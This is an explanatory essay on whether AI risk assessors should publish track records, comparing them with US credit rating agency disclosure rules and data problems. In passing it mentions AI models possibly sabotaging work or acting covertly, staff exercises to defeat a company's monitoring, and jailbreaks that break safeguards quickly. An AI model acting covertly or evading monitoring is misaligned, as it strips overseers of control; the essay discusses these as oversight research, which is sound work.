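# Should AI Risk Assessors Be Required to Publish How Their Past Judgments Held Up?

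## AI risk assessors, rating agencies and the argument for a published record

Companies that build advanced AI systems, along with a few outside groups and government institutes, publish judgments about how dangerous those systems are. For example, they might judge that a new model cannot yet run a research project by itself, or that the risk of its contributing to a catastrophe is very low. Anyone who issues such a judgment is an assessor. An assessor's track record is a list of its past judgments, each matched to what later happened by a stated rule, with summary statistics. No AI assessor routinely publishes one. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay and bonds are to be repaid, have had to publish theirs in the United States since 2007. The proposal is to place a similar requirement on AI assessors.

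### Who assesses AI risk, and what they issue

Developers assess their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card (a document of test results and analysis) with each model it releases. Since February 2026 it has also published risk reports, which assess the risks of its models at a given date and are meant to appear every three to six months. Such documents are based on a safety framework, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a company-wide plan that identifies dangerous capabilities and, for each one, sets a level above which the developer must add safeguards. A statement that a model has or has not reached such a level is a threshold judgment. This judgment matters because "not yet" lets the developer continue with its existing safeguards.

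Outside evaluators review developers' work or test the models directly. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, does both. The 2026 entries in its *Updates* include reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, brief pre-release evaluations of new models, and two exercises in which staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal monitoring. Reviewers do not always side with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

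The evaluations can be very short. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the tasks were too easy to establish the limit of its abilities. Based partly on trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from the developer. This capability judgment is dated, hedged and fairly specific, which makes it about as good a candidate for later checking as the field offers.

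Governments have assessors too. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The British institute also tested Mythos 5 in 2026, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions.

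The last kind of assessor writes safety cases and is usually the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe until someone shows otherwise. In their illustrative sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides.

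A risk report and a safety case can be the same document. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. A later talk on that work was titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. Few of them could redo the assessors' work, because most of the information they would need is confidential and they lack the expertise to interpret it.

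### A risk report from August 2026

Anthropic published its current risk report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It covers an unreleased internal model as well as the ones on sale. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August list eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend. These include claims that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The pages then list four limitations, including that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes. The overall rating for misalignment risk is "low", up from "very low" in February.

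Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first in the series, explains that the reports carry out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. They cover all the company's activities, including models it runs only internally. The February summary gives a one-line verdict on each of four dangers. Sabotage by AI models and help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons were both rated "very low but not negligible". Automated research was rated "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". From these verdicts Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. The report therefore both informs outsiders and forms part of the company's public justification for continuing.

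Anyone compiling a track record from these documents could easily find the dates and judgments, but would have more trouble checking the judgments against outcomes. Seven of the eight August claims use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". A year without a catastrophe is consistent with "very low", but nearly as consistent with "moderate". Threshold judgments look easier to check, because a later test may show that a model had the ability all along. The compiler would still have to decide which wording of a threshold to use, since Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between the February and August reports.

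### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

A developer that judges its own models has a stake in the result. Funding creates less of a conflict of interest for outside evaluators than one might expect. Donations fund METR, for example, which reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it access to models and free usage, and *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes it as having no financial relationship with Anthropic.

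The developer controls access, which gives it a say over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative but leaving METR free to state its highest-level conclusions. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

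Anthropic moved towards closer scrutiny in mid-October 2026, shortly before METR published those two documents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators, and set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, for two reasons. The first is that, by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. The second is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The second reason is more serious because it would hold even if no one at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission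 for its next assessment has a reason to be agreeable in the current one, regardless of who pays its staff.

### Why rating agencies are the comparison

Bond markets have had a version of this problem for decades. A rating agency grades debt on a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, and the borrower that issues the bond typically chooses and pays the agency, an arrangement called issuer-pays. In the US, agencies registered with the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), are called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). There were ten in March 2024, and three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, took 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024).

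The arrangement came under suspicion in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Private issues of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from pools of home loans, reportedly grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1.145 trillion in 2006. Many contained subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit. The big three gave many of these securities AAA grades and later downgraded many of them, often to below investment grade, or "junk". By early 2007 such structured products reportedly brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, and an issuer unhappy with one agency could look for a more lenient one. But the Congressional Research Service also lists explanations that involve no bad faith. The agencies all believed that house prices would keep rising, and their models left out the periods when prices had fallen. Their grades for corporate bonds reportedly did not have the same problems. A track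 record published in 2005 would therefore probably have shown years of sound corporate grades and very little that was relevant to the new product. AI assessors face a similar problem with each new generation of models.

Before the crash, the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 put registered agencies under SEC oversight and required them to disclose how their ratings had performed. After it, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added disclosure and reporting duties, created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC, and gave the SEC power to deregister an agency. Congress had less success with the conflict of interest that arises when issuers pay for their own ratings. It told the SEC to study assigning agencies to structured products at random. The SEC staff reported in 2012 that this might help but that issuers could still shop for extra ratings, and the SEC did not pursue it. Dodd-Frank also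 exposed agencies to the legal liability that accountants bear for misstatements. The big three responded by refusing to let their ratings appear in the offering documents for asset-backed securities, and the SEC in effect suspended the liability for those securities. Issuers still pay for ratings, and agencies must still disclose how their ratings performed, so the agencies are useful evidence of what publication achieves while the conflict of interest remains.

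The comparison between AI risk assessors and rating agencies has limits. Agencies rate many bonds, and a default is easy to identify because the borrower misses a payment. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and harm from them is hard to attribute. If someone uses a chatbot while planning an attack, people can argue for years over how much the chatbot contributed. Agencies also use similar rating scales, whereas each AI developer words its own thresholds. A developer that writes its own risk report is like a borrower grading its own bonds, which the issuer-pays model, despite its faults, does not allow. Finally, a warning about an AI model can lead the developer to add safeguards that prevent the harm, making the warning look mistaken.

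### The argument for a duty

The case for requiring AI assessors to publish a track record rests on five premises.

1. **The judgments can be checked later.** For enough of them, someone can state in advance what would count as right or wrong, and the answer arrives while it is still of use.
2. **The results can be summarised and compared fairly.** An assessor that takes on hard cases should not look worse than one that sticks to easy cases, and no one should be able to improve the figures by dropping awkward entries.
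3. **Those who rely on assessments would act on the record.** Insurers, regulators, boards or customers would give more weight to assessors who had been right, and less to the others.
4. **Assessors would respond by judging better.** The danger is that they would only become vaguer, or call everything risky to avoid a missed warning (a judgment of low risk followed by the harm or capability it ruled out).
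5. **The costs are bearable, and assessors would not publish a fair record unless made to.** The costs include staff time and the exposure of confidential information.

If all five premises hold, the law should require assessors to publish track records in a common form. Without the first, however, there is nothing to publish, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge them by their reasoning. This could replace track records as well as complement them, since it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If Cotra is right about most present claims, the sensible first duty would be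 to write judgments that someone can check.

It may be possible to check individual judgments even when totals would mislead because the cases are too few or too different. Assessors could then still publish each judgment, with an account of what happened, and leave out percentages and league tables.

The third and fourth premises describe two routes to the same benefit, and a duty to publish needs only one of them to work. Readers who leave a poor assessor for a better one get better assessments even if no assessor learns anything. Assessors might also learn from their own scores while the public ignores them, although a confidential scoring exercise could then do much of the same good with fewer drawbacks. But if readers act on the record and assessors become more cautious to protect themselves, publication could leave the judgments less informative than before.

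The fifth premise makes two claims, and each would call for a different policy if it were false. If assessors would publish fair records anyway, a shared scoring standard would be enough, without a law. If they would not, but full publication would expose too much, the record could go to a supervisor. Brundage and colleagues propose roughly this kind of body, an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees company auditors. They also want public assessments of how good the auditors are, which a supervisor with the full records could publish without releasing the underlying files.

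## How rating agencies publish their record, and whether the records can be compared

Rating agencies have had to publish their performance records since 2007, but for years readers could not use the figures to compare agencies because each agency calculated them differently. The SEC did not prescribe a common method until 2014. AI assessors' records will probably be at least as hard to compare, because assessors have fewer cases and the outcomes are less clear.

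### The first rules

An agency that wants to register as an NRSRO applies to the SEC on Form NRSRO. Exhibit 1 of the form contains the agency's performance statistics, which under the 2006 Act must cover short, medium and long periods. Under SEC Rule 17g-1, the agency must publish the form and its first nine exhibits within ten business days of registration. It must then update the statistics within 90 days of the end of each calendar year.

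The Act did not specify which statistics to report. The SEC (2007) noted that agencies typically reported how often ratings at each grade had ended in a default or a downgrade, and asked for comments on whether to standardise the inputs, periods and formulas. Three commenters favoured this because it would make agencies easier to compare. Others objected that agencies had different rating methods and definitions of default, and that a standard measure could interfere with how they rated. The SEC declined to set one for the time being and told each agency to explain its figures in enough detail for users to understand them. It also put off the idea of checking ratings against later falls in a bond's market price, which would have given quicker results than waiting for defaults.

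Congress gave the SEC 270 days to finish the rules. The SEC could tell agencies how to report their results, but the Act barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

Several rating agencies published performance figures before the SEC required it, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Most of these agencies published some form of default rate, but the periods, regions and industries they covered varied considerably. The requirement made the most difference to agencies that had only just registered. The earlier publication is some evidence that assessors will publish a record voluntarily, though each will choose its own form.

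From April 2009, the SEC's expanded rules required Exhibit 1 to give default rates and transition rates over one, three and ten years for each class of ratings, such as those for corporate borrowers or asset-backed securities. A default rate is the share of a group of ratings that defaulted during the period, and a transition rate is the share that moved from one grade to another. Transition rates include upgrades as well as downgrades, so they can show which ratings started too low.

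The SEC also wanted outsiders to be able to do their own calculations, so it ordered agencies to release rating histories. A history lists each action on a rating, such as an upgrade, with its date. Rule 17g-2(d) came to contain two versions of this duty:

- **A 10 percent sample.** From August 2009, an agency paid by issuers had to publish the histories of a random tenth of its outstanding ratings in every class where it had at least 500 issuer-paid ratings. It could hold back each new action for six months.
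- **Full histories of newer ratings.** From June 2010, every agency had to publish the history of every rating it had begun on or after 26 June 2007. It could hold back an action for 12 months if the issuer had paid for the rating, and for 24 months if not.

The longer delay protected agencies that live on subscriptions, whose customers might stop paying if they could soon get the ratings free.

### How to read a transition matrix

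Agencies present transition and default rates together in a table called a transition matrix. GAO illustrates this with a hypothetical agency in 2009. On 1 January, the agency groups the borrowers it rates into cohorts by grade. On 31 December, it checks whether each borrower has changed grade or defaulted.

The AAA cohort has 149 members. At the end of the year 93.3% of them are still AAA, 5.4% have fallen to AA and 1.3% to A, which works out at 139, 8 and 2 borrowers. Those figures make up the first row. The A cohort has 1,181 members, of which 91.3% stay where they were, 1.3% rise to AA and 6.9% fall to BBB. A further 0.2% fall to BB, and the agency withdraws its rating from the remaining 0.3%. Repeating this for every grade gives the whole matrix, in percent, with a dash for zero:

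| Grade on 1 January | Cohort size | AAA | AA | A | BBB | BB | B | CCC | CC | Default | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 149 | 93.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AA | 543 | 0.4 | 92.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| A | 1,181 | – | 1.3 | 91.3 | 6.9 | 0.2 | – | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| BBB | 1,266 | – | 0.2 | 3.6 | 90.4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.3 |
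| BB | 700 | – | – | 0.3 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 6.9 | 0.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 541 | – | – | – | 0.2 | 8.7 | 83.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| CCC | 47 | – | – | – | 2.1 | – | 19.1 | 68.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CC | 40 | – | – | – | – | – | 20.0 | 20.0 | – | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The diagonal gives the share of each cohort whose grade did not change. The default column gives the one-year default rate for each grade. For B, it is 0.7%, or 4 of 541 borrowers. If the agency has ranked its borrowers correctly, the default rate should rise down the column. Lower grades should also be less stable, because GAO treats stability as one sign of a sound borrower.

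This agency passes the test overall, but the middle of the column is weak evidence. BBB and BB both show a default rate of 0.1%, which in cohorts of 1,266 and 700 means one default each. The unrounded rates, 0.08% and 0.14%, are in the right order, but one more BBB default would have raised the BBB rate to 0.16% and reversed it. A year's results for nearly 2,000 borrowers are therefore almost no evidence of whether the agency can tell a BBB borrower from a BB one.

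Three-year and ten-year matrices work the same way from an earlier start date, and they can show different results for the same borrower. Suppose an agency rates a company BBB, raises it to AA after three years, then lowers it to A in the eighth year and back to BBB in the ninth. The company appears unchanged in the ten-year matrix. In the three-year matrix, which starts while the company is still AA, it appears to have dropped two full grades.

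### Ten agencies and many methods

GAO examined the 2009 figures of all ten agencies then registered, focusing on corporate borrowers and structured products such as mortgage-backed securities. It concluded that users could not compare transition rates or default rates across agencies, although the rule was meant to make such comparisons possible.

One difference was the choice of years. Some agencies reported only the most recent cohorts, so their three-year figures tracked the ratings they had in place in 2007. Others averaged over many cohorts, in one case going back to 1981. GAO considers both methods valid. Recent cohorts show how ratings performed in particular conditions, while an average is a better guide when future conditions are unknown. But the choice mattered a great deal in 2009, because three-year figures for the 2007 cohort covered little except the financial crisis, while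 the crisis made up only a few of the years in the average since 1981.

Agencies also differed in which rating they used. Most grouped borrowers by their rating at the start of the period, but two used the first rating they had ever given each borrower. One of these two counted any default between 1983 and 2009, so a company that began as AAA and went bankrupt 26 years later would count against the AAA grade, even if the agency had downgraded it long before. First ratings make more sense for structured products, which usually do not last for decades.

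A further choice was whether to allow for the time at which borrowers left the cohort. The simple method divides the number of defaults by the size of the cohort. The conditional method works out a survival rate for each year, which is the share of borrowers still in the cohort at the start of that year that did not default during it. The three-year default rate is then

1 − (first-year survival × second-year survival × third-year survival).

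If the agency withdraws no ratings, the two methods give the same result. To see the effect of withdrawals, suppose a cohort has 100 bonds. Each year for three years, two bonds default and the agency withdraws its ratings from ten others.

| Method | Calculation | Three-year default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, withdrawn ratings left in | 6 / 100 | 6.0% |
| Simple, withdrawn ratings taken out | 6 / 70 | 8.6% |
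| Conditional, withdrawn ratings taken out as they leave | 1 − (98/100 × 86/88 × 74/76) | 6.7% |

All three rows cover the same bonds with the same ratings. An investor who saw 6.0% from one agency and 8.6% from another would think the first had done better.

Nine agencies rated corporate borrowers, and no more than two of them calculated default rates the same way, even by the broad categories GAO used. GAO could not work out the method one of the nine used. Another agency left defaults out of its transition rates, so readers could not see whether any of its highly rated borrowers had gone straight to default.

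Four agencies also gave percentages without the number of ratings behind them. A default rate of 20% might then mean one borrower in five or 10,000 in 50,000, and the second would be far better evidence. One agency reported how many ratings had changed but not how many it had started with, so nobody could calculate a rate.

The SEC's staff told GAO that they had written the rules to a tight deadline and could revise them once everyone had some experience. That was reasonable for a new regime. But the 2007 approach of letting agencies choose their own statistics as long as they explained them had failed, because even a reader who understood every explanation could not convert one agency's figure into another's without the underlying data.

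### Withdrawn ratings

The most serious problem concerned ratings that agencies had withdrawn. This is often harmless, because the bond has matured and the borrower has repaid it. But an agency may also withdraw a rating because it lacks information or because the borrower has stopped paying for the rating. In those cases, the agency stops tracking the bond before it is known whether the borrower will repay it.

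Some agencies counted withdrawn ratings when they calculated rating stability, and others removed them. In GAO's example, an agency has 100 borrowers rated BBB at the start of a period. It withdraws 25 of the ratings, and the other 75 borrowers are still BBB at the end. Stability is 75% (75 out of 100) if the agency counts the withdrawn ratings in the cohort, and 100% (75 out of 75) if it removes them.

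Both ways of handling withdrawn ratings can make the published default rate too low. If an agency leaves these ratings in the cohort, it counts the borrowers as not having defaulted unless it hears otherwise, which GAO thinks probably understates the true rate. Removing them assumes that withdrawals are unrelated to the chance of default. The published rate will still be too low if troubled borrowers are more likely to lose their ratings, perhaps because they stop supplying information.

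The CC row of the matrix shows how large the uncertainty can be. Of 40 borrowers, 8 defaulted and the agency withdrew its ratings from 16. The default rate is 20% with the withdrawn ratings included and 33% with them excluded. If all 16 had then defaulted that year without anyone recording it, the true rate would have been 60%.

Rating agencies have found defaults among borrowers they no longer rated. One told GAO that about 20% of the defaults it reported for companies, financial institutions and insurers came after it had withdrawn the rating. If that agency had stopped tracking those borrowers, a reported default rate of 5% would have fallen to 4% with no improvement in its ratings. Of four agencies that GAO asked, three tracked borrowers after withdrawal and one did not. Other things being equal, those three would report higher default rates than the fourth because they kept checking.

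AI developers may often retire a model or change its safeguards before anyone learns whether the original assessment was right. An assessor's track record could look much better than the judgments deserved if it left out these cases or counted them all as successes.

### Why the raw data did not help

Rating histories were meant to let outsiders compare agencies despite these differences by applying one method to all their data. GAO tried this with the 10 percent samples from seven agencies but could not produce reliable statistics.

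The SEC had not specified the data fields precisely enough, and no agency published a guide to its variables, so GAO had to ask what several agencies' variables meant. In three samples, some rating histories did not begin with the first rating. One agency did not regard default as part of its rating scale, so its sample recorded no defaults.

Better labels would not have fixed the samples' other problems. Agencies drew them from outstanding ratings, which excluded every rating they had already withdrawn. The samples were also too small for studying rare events, and three of them contained no defaults or similar failures. They were little use for comparing two agencies on the same bond, because if each agency picks a tenth of its ratings at random, a bond rated by both has about a 1% chance of appearing in both samples.

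The full histories had a different gap. They contained every rating the rule covered, but the rule excluded any borrower that an agency had first rated before 26 June 2007, and most large, established companies fell into that group. GAO searched one agency's file for Ford, General Electric and Allstate, all of which the agency rated at the time, and found no overall rating for any of them. Another agency pointed out that new corporate borrowers tend to have low grades. A default rate calculated from the file would therefore have described a riskier set of companies than the agency rated.

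### What the SEC standardised in 2014

Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to ensure that rating agencies' disclosures were comparable, were clear to investors with varying levels of expertise, and included withdrawn ratings. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) set out the final rules. The changes to Exhibit 1 took effect in January 2015, more than seven years after agencies were first required to publish their records.

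Every agency must now build its matrices from a single cohort for each period, ending with the most recent calendar year. The SEC chose this over an average because it is easier to calculate and understand, and shows recent performance more clearly. DBRS, one of the smaller agencies, objected that single-cohort results are volatile, especially for agencies with few ratings. The SEC responded by requiring agencies to list the number of ratings beside every grade, so that readers can judge how reliable each percentage is. An agency that prefers averages may publish them elsewhere and link to them.

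The rules also define what counts as one rating. A large company may have dozens of bonds, and counting each one would let a few big borrowers dominate the figures, so agencies count each company or government once. They count each rated structured security separately because each has its own risk of default. The SEC also split structured products into seven groups, including residential and commercial mortgage securities, so that good results in one could not hide bad results in another.

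Each rating in the cohort must end in exactly one of five ways:

1. It has the same grade at the end of the period.
2. It has a different grade at the end of the period.
3. It defaulted at any time during the period.
4. The issuer paid off the debt in full, and the agency withdrew the rating for that reason.
5. The agency withdrew the rating for some other reason.

The percentages in each row must add up to 100, so the agency can no longer remove withdrawn ratings from the cohort.

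The SEC uses a sample ten-year matrix to show how an agency could understate its default rate. Of the 3,600 ratings in the BBB cohort, 144, or 4%, end in default. If the rules counted only ratings that stood at default on the last day, the agency could withdraw 100 of them after the borrowers had defaulted and report a rate of 1.2%. The rules therefore count a default at any point in the period, whatever the agency does with the rating afterwards.

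Downgrade rates are harder to protect from manipulation. In the same cohort, 1,332 ratings, or 37%, have fallen below BBB by the end date. The agency could cut that figure to 26% by withdrawing 400 of these ratings before then. The 2014 rules do not forbid this, but the agency would have to report the 400 in the column for other withdrawals, where a suspicious reader could see that they made up 11% of the cohort.

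The common definition of default was more disputed. Under the rules, a rating counts as a default if the borrower missed a payment, the principal was written down, or the agency itself declared a default. The SEC added the write-down test after S&P pointed out that some mortgage securities only promise to pass on whatever money comes in, so investors can lose part of their capital without anyone missing a payment. Better Markets, an advocacy group, complained that including each agency's own definition defeated the purpose of a standard. The SEC replied that an agency's definition could only add defaults to the count, and would rarely do so because the other two tests were already broad.

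DBRS also thought that imposing a definition came close to regulating the ratings themselves, which the law forbids. The SEC sensibly lets agencies use any definition when they rate but requires the common one when they report their results. A regulator could likewise set rules for how AI risk assessors report their track records without telling them how to test a model.

The new rules did not solve the problem of defaults after withdrawal. The SEC had asked whether agencies should have to keep tracking borrowers after they stopped rating them. Moody's and S&P said no, and the SEC did not require it. Readers can therefore only calculate a range for the true default rate. If 4% of a cohort defaulted and the agency withdrew its ratings of another 3% for other reasons, the true rate is between 4% and 7%. Listing paid-off debt in a separate column narrows this range, because repaid debt cannot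 default. The column helps less with overall ratings of companies, which do not mature as bonds do, so their withdrawals normally fall under "other".

The SEC also rewrote the requirement to publish rating histories. It abolished the 10 percent sample and moved the requirement for full histories to Rule 17g-7(b), which lists the data that must accompany each rating action, including the date, the type of action, the resulting grade and a standard identifier for the borrower or bond. The SEC kept the delays of 12 and 24 months. It also let each agency keep its own definition of default, this time deliberately, so that when several agencies rate the same bond, readers can see which was slow to acknowledge the default.

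The histories now include older borrowers such as Ford, but they go back only to mid-2012, three years before the final rule took effect. The SEC had proposed to cover every rating outstanding in June 2007. Agencies objected that they had been required to keep the relevant records for only three years, and Moody's said that reconstructing the rest would take tens of thousands of hours. The final rule therefore leaves out a mortgage security that an agency rated AAA in 2006 and stopped rating in 2011, although ratings like that were the reason for the reform. Lawmakers who may one day require AI assessors to publish their past judgments would need to make them keep the records first.

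The European Union has given more of the work to a public body. Its 2009 regulation requires rating agencies to send their past ratings and performance data, in a standard form, to a public repository run by the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator. A body that holds every agency's data can apply one formula to all of it and correct that formula later without asking the agencies to start again. But the body cannot supply outcomes that no agency recorded. Easy access also doesn't guarantee that people will look at the data. In the US, the rating agency DBRS told the SEC that about one person a month looked at its rating histories, though it was arguing against a wider disclosure duty at the time.

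### Differences that a common method cannot remove

Even if every agency published its record in the same matrix, the agencies would have rated different borrowers. When GAO wrote its review, one registered agency, Realpoint, rated only commercial mortgage securities, and two Japanese agencies concentrated on Japanese borrowers. If Japanese companies had a good decade, those two agencies would have shown low default rates even if their analysts were poor. Dividing the figures into narrower classes makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer ratings in each class. DBRS and S&P warned the SEC that some classes could become too small to produce meaningful statistics.

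Agencies also mean different things by the same grade. Their published definitions rank the grades but don't specify how much risk each carries, so BBB at one agency may be safer than BBB at another. The meaning can also shift within one agency. GAO cites a study by Blume, Lim and MacKinlay, which found evidence that an agency had become stricter between 1978 and 1995, giving lower ratings in later years to firms with the same observable characteristics. A lower default rate for BBB might then mean only that the agency had started giving BB to weaker companies it would previously have rated BBB.

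Because a grade carries no stated probability, nobody can say whether a BBB default rate of 4% is too high or too low. Readers can check only whether lower grades default more often. S&P told the SEC that a measure of ranking, such as the Gini coefficient, would be a better test of such a scale. It is calculated by lining up all the borrowers from the lowest grade to the highest and counting how quickly the defaults accumulate. If the ratings are good, most of the defaults are among the few lowest-rated borrowers, whereas if they are worthless, the lowest-rated tenth has only about a tenth of the defaults. The measure avoids the question of what BBB means, but the result still depends on who is being rated, because ranking is easier when an agency's clients range from the strongest companies to the nearly bankrupt than when they are all much alike. Verdicts in AI risk reports, such as "very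 low" and "low", have the same weakness as the grades, because without numbers attached, a record could test only their order.

Stability is also hard to interpret. Two agencies told users that they rate "through the cycle", meaning that they try to judge how a borrower would cope in good times and bad, so they may not react to news at once. Another said that it changed its ratings more often to reflect current conditions, which will produce more movement in a transition matrix. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the investor wanted a steady or an up-to-date opinion.

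The fairest way to compare two agencies is to look at bonds they have both rated, so that neither benefits from having had easier cases. The full histories make this possible. But some agencies grade only the likelihood of default, while others also consider how much investors would lose. Suppose two bonds are equally likely to default, but in a default one would repay 80 cents on the dollar and the other 20. An agency that grades only the likelihood of default should give both the same grade, while one that also considers losses should grade the first bond higher. Two assessors of the same AI model could disagree in the same way if one judged whether the model could help with an attack and the other judged how much damage the attack would do.

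## Which AI judgments can be checked later, and how many it takes

Rating agencies can fill in a transition matrix because a borrower either makes its payments or misses one. Judgments about AI risk rarely have such clear outcomes. Outsiders can check some of them within weeks by rerunning a test or getting past a safeguard, but checking an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would require more outcomes than anyone will ever collect. Anyone designing a track record therefore has to sort the judgments by what would show them right or wrong.

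### Five kinds of judgment

| Judgment | Later event that checks it | Who could rule on it | What spoils the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability ("the model cannot do this task") | Someone gets the same model to do it | Any evaluator with access to that version | The developer updates or retires the model |
| Threshold judgment ("the model is below the level that requires stronger safeguards") | A later test, or real use, shows the ability | An evaluator who applies the threshold as it read on the original date | The developer rewords the threshold, or the tests become too easy |
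| Claim that safeguards hold | An attacker gets past them, or an audit finds one switched off | Outside testers, auditors with access to logs, incident investigators | Nobody attacked in earnest, or the claim covered only some users |
| Dated forecast | The date arrives | Anyone, if the forecaster published a rule for deciding | Vague wording, or action that the forecast itself prompted |
| Probability of catastrophe | A catastrophe, or a very long run without one | A public inquiry | Too few cases, harm that nobody traced, or safeguards that prevented the harm |

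A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but repeated failures don't prove it, because the testers may have missed a better way to prompt the model. Collman, Rogero and Brewer's critique of five AI companies' safety frameworks, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, points out that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. It found that several frameworks treat the ability measured as the model's full ability. An entry for a "cannot" claim should therefore state how hard anyone later tried to refute it. A claim that fifty teams tried hard to refute without success deserves more credit than one that nobody revisited, though a simple table would list both as "still standing".

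Threshold judgments have the same weakness, and the tests behind them can also saturate, meaning that better models no longer score higher. According to Webull, Anthropic judged in August 2026 that its models did not meet its threshold for automated research, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Rerunning a saturated test a year later would reveal nothing, and people might dispute whether a harder replacement measured the same ability.

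Claims about safeguards can be checked very quickly. Collman and colleagues write that protections against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, tend to fail within days or even minutes of release. But outsiders can test only the systems they can access. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and The Next Web learned of it from the company's own risk report. Someone testing the public product would have had little chance of discovering this.

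Estimates of catastrophic risk are the hardest to check, and a good record of judging capabilities does not show that an assessor's risk estimates are accurate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability score as one input to a risk estimate. The amount of harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and which steps lie between the model's answer and the damage, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

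Successful safeguards also make warnings harder to check, because a year without harm doesn't show whether the warning was right or needless. If an evaluator warns that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen and the developer adds a filter, a team could check that claim by removing the filter in a secure setting and seeing whether the model gives the help. The test would not show whether anyone would have used that help.

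Harm can also occur without anyone connecting it to a model. For example, the victim of an attack made through an ordinary user account may see no sign that AI was involved. METR lists among its work an investigation of how AI agents behaved and reasoned in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so an outside body can evidently judge such an incident. But reconstructing an agent's reasoning requires records that usually only the company running the agent has.

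The conditions attached to a judgment can reduce the number of events that could test it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside four large developers. Its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, so an incident in May would not contradict it. Stating the window is good practice, but such a short one leaves few chances for events to show that the judgment was wrong.

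### Wrong at the time, or overtaken later

A judgment that is later revised should count as bad only if the assessor could have known better at the time, from evidence it had or could have obtained with reasonable effort.

Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and the assessor judges it to be below a threshold of 50%. In March, another team gets the same model to complete 60%. The January judgment was wrong if the team used a prompting method that had been public since the previous autumn, but if the method was invented in February, the judgment was reasonable when it was made and is now out of date.

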